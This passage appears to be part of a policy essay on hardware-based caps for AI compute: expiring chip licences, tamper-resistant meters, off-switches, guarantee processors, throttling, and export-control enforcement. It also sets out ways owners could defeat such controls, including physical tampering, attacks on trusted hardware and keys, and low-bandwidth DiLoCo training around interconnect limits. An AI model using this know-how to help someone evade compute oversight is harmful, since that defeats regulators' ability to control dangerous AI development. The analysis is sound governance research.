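- Firmware verification with rollback protection. Verification keeps altered firmware off the chip, and rollback protection keeps the owner from reinstalling an old version that never asked for a licence.
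- Secure memory that keeps its contents without power. It holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licences, so an owner must not be able to edit it.

Three other features would help but matter less. The chip could sign reports (attestation) showing which firmware it runs and which licences it has used. Several meters could count use in different ways, so that interfering with one would cause a mismatch. Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging could expose or prevent physical attacks.

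Petrie says existing chips with the highly important features could support the scheme within a year. His evidence is Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. Because rollback protection requires some secure memory, Petrie infers that the H100 has that too. He estimates that a trial version of the firmware would take three months and a sturdier one six. He thinks the job would be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

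These were rough estimates by someone outside the company, and the documents do not show how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If the chip burns one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last just over two years with eight-day licences. The fuses might run out sooner, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off and needs a new licence after each restart. With monthly licences, 100 fuses would last about eight years, but a regulator who wanted a chip to stop might have to wait a month.

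A chip without enough secure memory could generate a random number each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip would not need to keep a record of old licences, but its owner would have to exchange messages with the regulator at every start before the chip could do any work.

Owners might also stockpile licences. A company with a year's supply could ignore a regulator's decision to issue no more. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a secure clock, so that a licence could expire on a given date even if unused. A clock seems better, but it requires new hardware.

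The hardest part of a quick rollout would be updating the chips already sold. Nvidia could load the new firmware onto new chips in the factory, but somebody would have to persuade existing owners to install an update that can only restrict them. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases. Like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, these measures would reach established cloud companies but not smugglers, whose chips would keep running the old firmware.

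### Meters that an owner cannot reset

AI chips already count much of what they do. According to Ansari, an H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data sent to other chips and power use. Programmers use these counters to find out why their code is slow, and can reset them whenever they like. A regulator's meter must not allow such resets, and must keep its total when someone unplugs the server.

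Keeping the total when the power is off is difficult. Flash memory holds its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't save the total after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. For rare events, such as the start of a new licence, the chip could record each one by burning a fuse.

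A regulator also has to choose what to count, much as BIS had to choose which speeds to cap. Counting arithmetic would affect training most, while counting memory transfers would affect generating answers most. Energy and clock cycles measure use of any kind. If the chip had several meters, the regulator could change its choice later through firmware.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Even with a good meter, a licence is useless unless the chip stops working when the licence expires. In the firmware design, a single mechanism controls whether the chip may run, so one successful attack on it is enough to bypass the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading that control across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as steering packets of data left or right.

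The blocks stop working unless the regulator keeps renewing their allowance of operations, so nobody has to send a shutdown signal, which might never reach a hidden chip with no internet connection. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, the owner passes the number to the regulator, and the regulator signs it and sends it back. If the signature matches a public key built permanently into the circuit, the allowance goes up. It falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

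An owner can't stockpile these licences, because each one is tied to a random number that the block has just generated. The drawback is that after a power cut, a whole cluster would stand idle until the regulator replied. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection would not stop a running cluster, and using satellite links or even couriers as a backup.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block and needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie assumes four transistors per gate, adds a little for the rest of the block, and estimates about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. But blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so their size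 is unlikely to make the idea unworkable.

The number of licences could be more of a nuisance. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and renewed twice a day, the regulator would have to sign 20 billion licences daily, or about 230,000 per second. A modest number of signing machines could probably handle that, but they would need to be extremely reliable because every licensed chip would depend on them.

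Petrie's blocks mainly control whether a chip can run, rather than how fast. A regulator could use them to ration the total number of operations, but a chip with a valid licence would still run at full speed. The blocks also have to be built into the silicon during manufacture, so the design can't be applied to existing chips.

### A second processor to apply the rules

Neither the firmware licence nor the security blocks can easily enforce a limit on a training run, because no single chip comes near such a limit. An H100 running at top speed for five years would do about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, so its own meter would not reach the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty would prohibit training. A regulator could divide the limit among 1,000 H100s, giving each an allowance of 10²¹ operations, which would last about 12 days. But the owner could then copy the partly trained model to another 1,000 chips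 and continue training. Enforcing the limit would therefore require someone to keep a running total for the model across all the chips used to train it.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using a second processor to enforce a cap. Their design, FlexHEG, puts a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out of the chip. The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned the three-part study.

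The guarantee processor would have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose eight chips each do 10²⁰ operations on a model and then pool their results. The model's true total is 8 × 10²⁰. If every chip recorded that total as its own and a regulator added the records, the result would be eight times too high. According to Ansari, the FlexHEG accounting can track operations without this error. By accounting for all the work an owner's chips did, it could also support negative claims, such as proof that the owner had not used them for a forbidden run.

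"Flexible" refers to the rules, which would arrive as certified firmware. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gives limits on the type and size of computations and a licence requirement as examples. Several countries would agree on the rules. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) explains that the designers wanted the mechanism to be fully open source so that rival governments could inspect it and confirm that it contained no hidden controls.

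The early hope was that chips could check compliance by themselves, without registries, location tracking or human inspectors. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought a fully automatic system "unlikely to be feasible", according to Ansari, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. They proposed instead that chips run on temporary licences that a group of governments would have to approve, either unanimously or by majority. This is a considerable retreat because it brings back the political bargaining that the automatic system was supposed to avoid, although the hardware would still make any agreement easier to check.

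Making a guarantee processor fast enough is an unsolved engineering problem. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, and a guarantee processor that encrypted and checked all of that traffic would have to keep up. If it couldn't, it would unintentionally cap interconnect bandwidth for every user, including those who obeyed the rules. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

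Designers have some choice about how much to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the study, covers versions integrated into new chips, versions retrofitted around existing ones, and weaker versions in firmware or software. Ansari would use the H100's existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and keep guarantee processors for international agreements. That division makes sense because the counters are cheap, but an owner can tamper with them through the firmware. A sealed processor concentrates the protection in one place, though it also concentrates the risk there, unlike the scattered security blocks.

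### Slowing a chip while it works

Most of these designs either stop a chip or leave it alone. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow one by degrees. Their team at Princeton University was mainly concerned with cases where an AI system seems to be misbehaving but nobody is sure enough to justify a complete shutdown. A regulator could use the same circuits to slow a chip whose licence had expired.

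The researchers simulated an A100 cycle by cycle and restricted different parts of its memory system. A core can get data from its own small shared memory, from a larger store called the L2 cache that serves the whole chip, or from the main memory outside the processor, which is the slowest. The researchers compared ten possible controls, chose four, and tested each of the four on two stages of running a language model: reading the user's prompt and generating the reply.

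| Control | Loss of speed when reading a prompt | Loss of speed when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache sends data at one-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory open to one-eighth as many accesses at once | 63% | 17% |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |

The two stages react so differently because they use data differently. When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together and uses the same data many times. If the cache is too small to hold that data, the cores have to keep fetching it from main memory. A longer delay hardly matters, because the cores have plenty of arithmetic to do while they wait. When the model generates text one token at a time, the cores have little to do while they wait, so a longer delay slows them down. But they also reuse little data, so a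 smaller cache barely affects them.

A regulator could therefore slow the writing of answers and leave prompt reading almost unaffected, or the reverse. This distinction fades as a company groups more requests together. In tests, the delay worked best on small batches and the other three controls worked best on large ones. The changeover came at a batch size between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. A throttle that relied on delay alone would be much less effective against a company that could fill very large batches.

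The researchers did not test training. Training involves large blocks of arithmetic, which makes it more like prompt reading than text generation, so the three controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too. Nobody has measured by how much.

The main argument for the four memory controls over simpler ones is that they slow language models more selectively. Cutting the clock speed of the chip's internal network to one-eighth slowed prompt reading by 87% and text generation by 59%, but a lower clock speed slows other programs too. Disabling cores slowed nearly everything. Under the memory controls, six ordinary programs for science, graphics and file conversion lost far less speed than the language model did, except for a scientific program that also depends heavily on shared memory. This selectivity would help a research centre that runs weather models on the same chips,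 but not a hospital whose transcription service is itself an AI model.

The circuits would add a negligible number of transistors to an A100, which has 54 billion. The largest design needs 10,680 flip-flops, circuits that each store a single bit, and the control on shared memory needs none. The designs reuse methods that chipmakers already know.

The controls that slow prompt reading also take effect quickly. Performance settled within about 5,000 cycles after a cut to shared memory access and 5,000 to 7,000 after a cut to the cache's sending rate. It took about 80,000 cycles to settle after the cache was shrunk, because old data stayed in the closed sections until new data replaced it. The paper gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. The simulation could not produce a comparable figure for the control that slows text generation,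 because much of the lost time showed up only at the end of each calculation.

Even the strongest single control left the chip with a fifth of its speed, far above RAND's 1%. An owner could make up the loss with five times as many chips. Combining two controls usually slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because both restricted the same traffic. For example, two controls that each halve the speed would typically leave more than a quarter of it together. A few pairs, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory, were more effective.

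These results come from a simulation of a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. The researchers expect the same pattern on newer chips, which have similar memory systems, but accept that the exact figures may change. They also argue that clever programming could not recover much of the lost speed, because the test programs were already highly optimised, but they did not have anyone try. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is a reason for caution, since its engineers redesigned a whole model around a limit on communication.

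The study also assumes a reliable way to trigger the slowdown. A detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, but this would require advances in understanding what AI models do internally. A trusted authority could instead send a signed signal, but an owner could block it by disconnecting the chip. Petrie's expiring licence avoids that weakness. A sensible combination would slow the chip whenever its licence lapsed, so the regulator could impose the slowdown by not renewing the licence.

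### How close these designs are

Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each for readiness. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have working systems or prototypes, and those rated "near-term" need only ordinary engineering. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" have no clear path to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
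|---|---|
| Export rules that limit chips before sale | Currently deployable |
| Licence checks built on security features already in commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licence checks that withstand a government with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the silicon | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
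| Approval by several parties before a training run can start | Speculative |

The gap between the two licensing entries explains much of the disagreement over how soon a cap could arrive. Petrie's one-year estimate is for firmware on chips whose owners mostly cooperate. A treaty between rivals would need the version that withstands a government's attempts to bypass it, which is a different engineering project. The Princeton study, published after Ansari's review, supplied a detailed circuit design but no physical chip, so the design would probably belong among the mechanisms that require R&D.

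*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that development would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years. Most of the difficulty is in protecting the hardware from its owner, since current chips already contain many of the other parts. The report recommends starting before that work is complete, first with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, backed by occasional inspections, and later generations would need fewer inspections.

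Chipmakers have little commercial reason to build in a cap, because customers would not choose a chip that someone else can switch off. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise easier access to export markets for chips with the right security features. In a later report, CNAS (2024) called for direct public funding. In Congress, the original Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce and Defense departments to assess "functionality throttling", which the government could then have mandated within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

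Ansari cites an estimate that a secure design, once ready, would take about four more years to spread widely enough to matter. Most of that time would be spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists among its sources an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of Nvidia computing power was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide less than 4% of the total computing power after four years, though they could still number in the millions. Development and deployment together would take five and a half to eight years, so a programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

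## Tampering, and the risks the mechanism creates

A performance cap has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who keeps the chip in a private building and can work on it for months. Computer security usually protects a machine's owner from other people, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that engineers designed the security features of today's AI chips for that purpose. The H100's features protect cloud customers from one another, and a RAND report quoted by Ansari warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

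An owner can disconnect a chip from the internet, control its power supply and buy spares to take apart. Destroying ten H100s to learn how to defeat the mechanism would cost about $300,000, very little compared with a cluster worth billions. But the owner must then repeat the attack on the rest of the cluster. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher sceptical of hardware controls, argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. If a team spends $5 million finding a software flaw shared by all 100,000 of its chips, the attack costs $50 per chip. If each chip instead needed $50,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $5 billion, more than the chips cost.

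### Companies, criminals and states

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. The table lists Ansari's three groups of adversaries, with a judgement of what hardware could plausibly achieve against each.

| Adversary | Likely approach | Plausible assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, loopholes in the rules | Good, if inspectors also make visits |
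| Criminal groups and other well-funded private organisations | Physical attacks on selected chips with equipment anyone can buy | Moderate: tampering can cost more than it is worth |
| States | Specialist laboratories; flaws hidden in chips during design or manufacture | Poor for preventing tampering; better for detecting it, if inspectors have access |

A company that cheats has to hide it from regulators and from most of its own staff. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that the risk of whistleblowers would limit such schemes to a few trusted employees. But its example, Volkswagen's rigging of emissions tests, involved dozens of people. That scheme lasted for years and was exposed by independent road tests rather than a whistleblower.

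Few criminal groups would want to train a frontier model, but they might unlock smuggled chips for someone who does. Ansari thinks such groups could already carry out some attacks on a chip's secret keys with commercially available tools.

A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert effort, or thousands if it no longer cared about being caught. Ansari seems too confident in calling it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. At $50,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, which a large government could afford if it had no other source of chips. Ansari worries more about a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control added during design or manufacture. It would be present in every chip in a production run at no extra cost per chip.

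### Keys, seals and self-destruction

Protection starts with the secret key that the maker fuses into each chip for signing attestations. If every chip has a different key, someone who extracts one can impersonate only that chip.

Secure boot and rollback protection should keep altered or outdated firmware off the chip, but neither is a complete defence. People with physical access have made some chips accept unsigned firmware by interfering with the chips' power supply. Rohlf adds that flaws are hard to fix when an adversary has the chip, because an owner who has found a useful flaw will not install the update that fixes it.

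A sealed enclosure makes physical access harder. Designers can line it with a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. In one version the chip derives its secret key from those properties, so breaking the mesh destroys the key even when the power is off. Similar enclosures have protected banks' cryptographic modules for decades. *Technical Options* counted four products with the highest American security rating and found no public report that anyone had broken them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM module in 2001, but they used a flaw in its software and left the enclosure intact.

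AI chips are harder to seal because they run hot. An enclosure for Nvidia's B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without leaving an opening for tools. Sealing also complicates repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, often because of faulty hardware. If technicians could not open a server without setting off its alarm, they would have to replace the whole sealed unit.

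The alarm could wipe the chip's keys, which would stop it from signing false reports but might leave it able to calculate. Permanently disabling the chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses, would prevent both, but would make false alarms expensive. If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, worth $30 million, or 1% of the price of the chips. The designers guess that developers would typically tolerate 1–2% of extra cost, or 5% if the law required it. One false alarm per decade would exceed both limits, at about 10% a year.

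None of this helps if the chip left the factory with a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues suggest that inspectors take random chips apart and compare the circuits with the approved design. This could catch a change made to a whole production run, because every sample would contain it. If only 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 H100s, worth $9 million in total, for a 95% chance of including an altered one. They would also have to recognise the change among 80 billion transistors, and O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden circuits are harder to find as chips grow more complex.

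### The record of trusted hardware

Many processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation often depends on it. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on Intel's version, SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that Intel processors used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could sign a false attestation that looked genuine.

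In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that a weakness in AMD's signature check let them load unauthorised low-level code onto some AMD processors. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let the operator of an AMD server interfere with supposedly protected programs. AMD released fixes for both.

The most relevant finding is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, they recovered attestation keys from a fully updated Intel processor. They could then make an AI job on an Nvidia chip appear to be running under protection when it was not. The weakness was in the server's main processor and memory, not in Nvidia's chip, but a regulator who relied on the attestation would still have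 been deceived. Intel and AMD responded that they did not design these products to withstand physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts Amazon to guard its buildings, but it doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the building's owner.

The best counterexample is the Secure Enclave, which protects keys in Apple's iPhones and has largely withstood attack. Rohlf replies that an adversary trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones. He is probably right, so the iPhone's record is stronger evidence that similar hardware would hold up against companies than that it would hold up against states.

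### When a broken seal is enough

Ansari would accept AI chips that are tamper-evident rather than unbreakable, so that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. International nuclear inspections follow the same reasoning. Inspectors do not physically prevent a government from diverting uranium, but they make it hard to do unnoticed.

The argument works well where inspectors can visit. If an owner had opened 1,000 of 10,000 sealed chips, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, provided the damage was visible. Experts have defeated some Cold War seals without leaving obvious traces. Doing so on a large share of a data centre's chips, in view of security cameras, would be much harder.

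Inspectors also have to find the damage in time. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 54 days. If inspectors came every six months, an owner could break the seals just after a visit, train a similar model and copy it elsewhere before the next visit. The inspectors would have proof of cheating, but they could not undo the training. Chips could send frequent signals that their seals were intact, and inspectors could visit early if the signals stopped.

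Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how quickly inspectors would have to detect cheating. In the model, an agreement would hold if inspectors caught cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at 75% or less. The result assumes that governments see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race and consider winning at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. Nobody knows whether the American and Chinese governments hold such views.

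Tamper evidence works only where inspectors have access. A company in Shenzhen with smuggled H100s has no reason to care about a broken seal, because no American inspector will see it. The same is true of a government that openly leaves a treaty and sends the inspectors home. *Technical Options* therefore treats tamper evidence as adequate for checking an owner's past use of chips, but calls for chips that disable themselves if the aim is to guarantee future use. Export controls, the only performance caps now in force, would need the more difficult option, self-disabling chips, because their main problem is chips that inspectors cannot reach.

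### Stolen keys and mass shutdowns

Stronger enforcement also makes the system more dangerous. A thief who copied a regulator's signing key could issue a licence for every smuggled chip. With the key for firmware updates, the thief could install harmful code on chips around the world. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia software. Those certificates did not protect the firmware on Nvidia's AI chips.

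Organisations usually keep their most valuable keys on machines with no internet connection. That would be difficult for a regulator using Petrie's off-switch design, which could require 230,000 signatures per second.

A mistake could do as much damage as a theft. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. An expiring licence gives people more time to react, depending on its length. If chips held eight-day licences with staggered expiry dates and no reserves, a one-day failure at the regulator would stop about one in eight chips, but it would stop all of them if they had to renew twice a day. Longer licences are therefore safer for honest users, though they also give cheaters more time.

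A hostile government might prefer sabotage that is harder to detect. *Technical Options* warns that such a government could use a hidden flaw to introduce small, unpredictable errors into a rival's AI work, and compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

Monitoring could also let a government use records of computing jobs to learn trade secrets or watch political opponents. If a chip may run only after a landmark server confirms its location, whoever controls the server can stop the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing this risk by hiding the chip's identity from the server and accepting servers run by several countries.

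Since American companies design most of the leading AI chips, the United States would probably control the keys unless governments agreed otherwise. Ansari expects many countries to find that unacceptable. CSIS compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software.

### China, Nvidia and the H20

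China raised this objection before any such requirement existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, weeks after Washington agreed to let sales resume. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. The regulator was also concerned about American proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

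The regulator did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor, and a chip that could support tracking does not necessarily track anyone. But American advocates of chip security had been arguing that Nvidia's existing chips contained most of the necessary parts, and Beijing could use their claims against the company.

Nvidia answered on 5 August with a statement in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips contained any of the three and urged American policymakers not to require them. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper chip, a failed American encryption scheme from the 1990s, as a warning. It did not object to optional software that customers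 control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

This argument is strong against a secret or permanent switch that one organisation controls, weaker against a published licensing scheme, and weaker still against a location check that cannot disable anything. Nvidia, which had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect, also listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use its processors, but a rule limited to data-centre AI chips would not affect most of those.

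Within days of the denial, a social media account linked to Chinese state television called the H20 unsafe, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The security fears may have been sincere, but Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, so its actions are poor evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

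Nvidia's position has since changed. Its Fleet Intelligence software was optional when introduced in December 2025, in line with the company's principle of user consent, but is now compulsory for neoclouds abroad. Congress has been more cautious about kill switches than about tracking. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act would have prohibited features that disabled a chip without due process.

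### Narrow functions, open designs and shared keys

The simplest way to limit abuse is to give the mechanism less power. A chip that can prove its location but cannot be switched off by anyone else gives a thief or foreign government much less to exploit. For chips that do need licences, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of computing that no authority could withdraw. It might cover small clusters and approved AI models, so that a hospital's transcription service would keep working if its licence lapsed. But regulators could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, such as approving a model that seemed harmless and turned out to be dangerous.

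Open designs, such as FlexHEG's open-source guarantee processor, address the suspicion of hidden functions. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) adds that owners could review any information before it left their buildings, and that chips would not have to contact a regulator secretly or continuously. With such a design, Nvidia could have given Beijing a better answer than a denial. That answer would still have been incomplete, because the design of the AI chip beside the open processor would remain a trade secret, and the chip could contain its own backdoor.

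Shared control is meant to prevent one government from changing the rules alone. The chip would accept a new rule only if enough governments had signed it. With five governments and a threshold of three, for example, a thief would need to steal three signing keys, and a government that wanted a new rule would need two others to sign it.

The best threshold depends on what the governments are signing. Requiring all five signatures is fairly safe for a new rule, because the old one stays in force if any government refuses. For licence renewals, the same requirement would let any one government shut down everyone's chips, because a chip stops when its licence isn't renewed. Accepting a licence from any single government would remove that danger, but a government could then license its own forbidden training run. Requiring three signatures is a compromise, though three allied governments could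 still use it against the other two.

Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and no settled answer to what happens when a government does not respond. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", but expect governments to impose some form of control anyway if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. Rival governments would want to help design the chips before trusting them, but *Technical Options* warns that this would also give each of them a chance to plant a flaw.

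## How owners make up for capped chips

Owners can make up for the lost computing power without tampering with capped chips. They can buy more chips, train with better algorithms, rent uncapped chips abroad or buy them from a country that does not apply the cap. These options range from very cheap to expensive.

### Six thousand slow chips for a thousand fast ones

If a cap holds each chip to one-sixth of its normal speed, an owner needs at least 6,000 capped chips to match 1,000 uncapped ones. The true number is somewhat higher, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for one another:

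capped chips needed = uncapped chips × (uncapped speed ÷ capped speed) ÷ relative efficiency

If the larger cluster were 90% as efficient as the smaller one, the owner would need about 6,700.

The H20 is the closest real example, since it does arithmetic at slightly less than one-sixth of the H100's speed. Six thousand chips with the H20's power limit would draw up to 2.4 megawatts, compared with 0.7 megawatts for 1,000 H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1.2 million a year. The chips themselves would cost far more, at $72 million ($12,000 each) compared with $30 million for the H100s.

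The cost of making up for capped communication is harder to estimate. Scher and Thiergart give a worked example based on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Each group held a full copy of the model and processed its own share of the text. Every 6.2 seconds, it had to send 812 gigabytes of proposed corrections, called gradients, and receive the averaged corrections from all the groups, which required 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

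A thousand chips make about eight such groups, and 6,000 make about 47. If the owner keeps the same training schedule, each group of capped chips still has to exchange 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, although it does only a sixth of the work in that time, so total traffic rises from about 1 terabyte per second to about 6. Breakdowns also increase with the number of chips. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 54-day run would stop about 29 times on 1,000 chips and 175 times on 6,000.

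Good engineers can reduce these losses, as DeepSeek's did on the H800. But the work takes up scarce talent and may produce little progress that outsiders can see. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that developers work hard just to keep the same share of their chips' top speed as clusters grow.

### Fast links inside a group, slow links outside

Since slow chips can replace fast ones only in large numbers, a regulator could limit how many chips can work together. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a design for this called the fixed set. Each chip belongs to a pod, a group of chips that exchange data at full speed. Connections outside the pod are deliberately slow, for example 1 gigabyte per second. A hospital could run a model inside one pod, but a developer could not easily combine a hundred pods to train a new one.

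In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips would test for altered firmware or extra chips in their group and disable themselves if they found either. Chips in large clusters break down often, so the design also needs a secure way to admit replacements. The alternative is an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of its partners and accept only a certain number of them, which a regulator could raise or lower. The most secure way to enforce this cap would be to encrypt all traffic between chips and control who gets the keys. The H100 can encrypt traffic to and from the server's main processor, but its faster direct links to other chips would need similar encryption circuits.

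Regulators could start by requiring data centres to use slow cables or keep pods physically apart, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. This simpler approach needs regular inspections but no new chips. Scher and Thiergart think such limits are feasible in under two years.

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would greatly slow ordinary training. Each group in the Llama example would need about 13.5 minutes to send its gradients after every 6.2 seconds of calculation. An attacker could still defeat the limit by tampering with only one chip per pod, because gradients can be averaged inside the pod before that chip sends them to the other pods. If opening a chip took $50,000 of laboratory work, the attack would cost about $390 for each of the 128 chips in the pod.

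### Training with little communication

A developer can also keep within the limit by communicating less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for perhaps 100 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends out only the total change to its copy.
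4. The sites average the changes and begin the next round from the result.

Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Developers can also compress the data. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the result, though only when fine-tuning an already trained model. They assume that the two reductions multiply, which would cut traffic about 10,000-fold. This is a rough guess, since nobody had tested the combination at that scale.

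| For a pod of 128 H100s | Data per second in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B | 131 gigabytes |
| Example limit for a fixed set | 1 gigabyte |
| Training with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 megabytes |
| Limit suggested by Scher and Thiergart | 125 kilobytes |
| Answering text questions | 85 kilobytes |

On these figures, the 1-gigabyte limit is 76 times too generous to stop low-communication training.

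The early experiments used small models. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a model of 150 million parameters while communicating 500 times less often. A later test with 1.1 billion parameters gave slightly worse results than ordinary training when the sites communicated 125 times less often, and the gap was wider at 500 times less often. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents and reported that its chips were computing 83% of the time.

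In 2025, DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo achieved results comparable to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google researchers extended this work in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which lets the other sites continue when one fails or falls behind. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and losing no quality on standard tests. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, or about 0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes, which is already below the 1-gigabyte limit.

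Adding more sites does not greatly increase the data each site must send. The usual averaging method passes data around a ring of sites, and each site sends an amount proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of sites. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all sites agree exactly after each round. This kept chips busier, and the models learned about as well as with standard DiLoCo.

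None of these experiments trained a frontier model. Training a 405-billion-parameter model requires sending about 34 times as much data per exchange as training a 12-billion-parameter one, although each training step usually takes longer too. The published results are good evidence that a few large sites can train a model together over ordinary long-distance links, but weaker evidence that someone could train a frontier model on hundreds of small pods.

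A stricter limit could still work. At 125 kilobytes per second, Scher and Thiergart's low-communication version of the Llama run would go about a hundred times slower. They also considered placing a model's layers in different pods and passing intermediate results between them. Even with generous assumptions, that run would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of Meta's rate.

However, loading the Llama model into a pod at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days, so operators would need to open a faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise those sessions, because the same connection could carry training updates. Pods that produce images or video might not work under the limit. A developer could still use isolated pods to write large amounts of training text, since this needs little communication, and then do the final training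 elsewhere.

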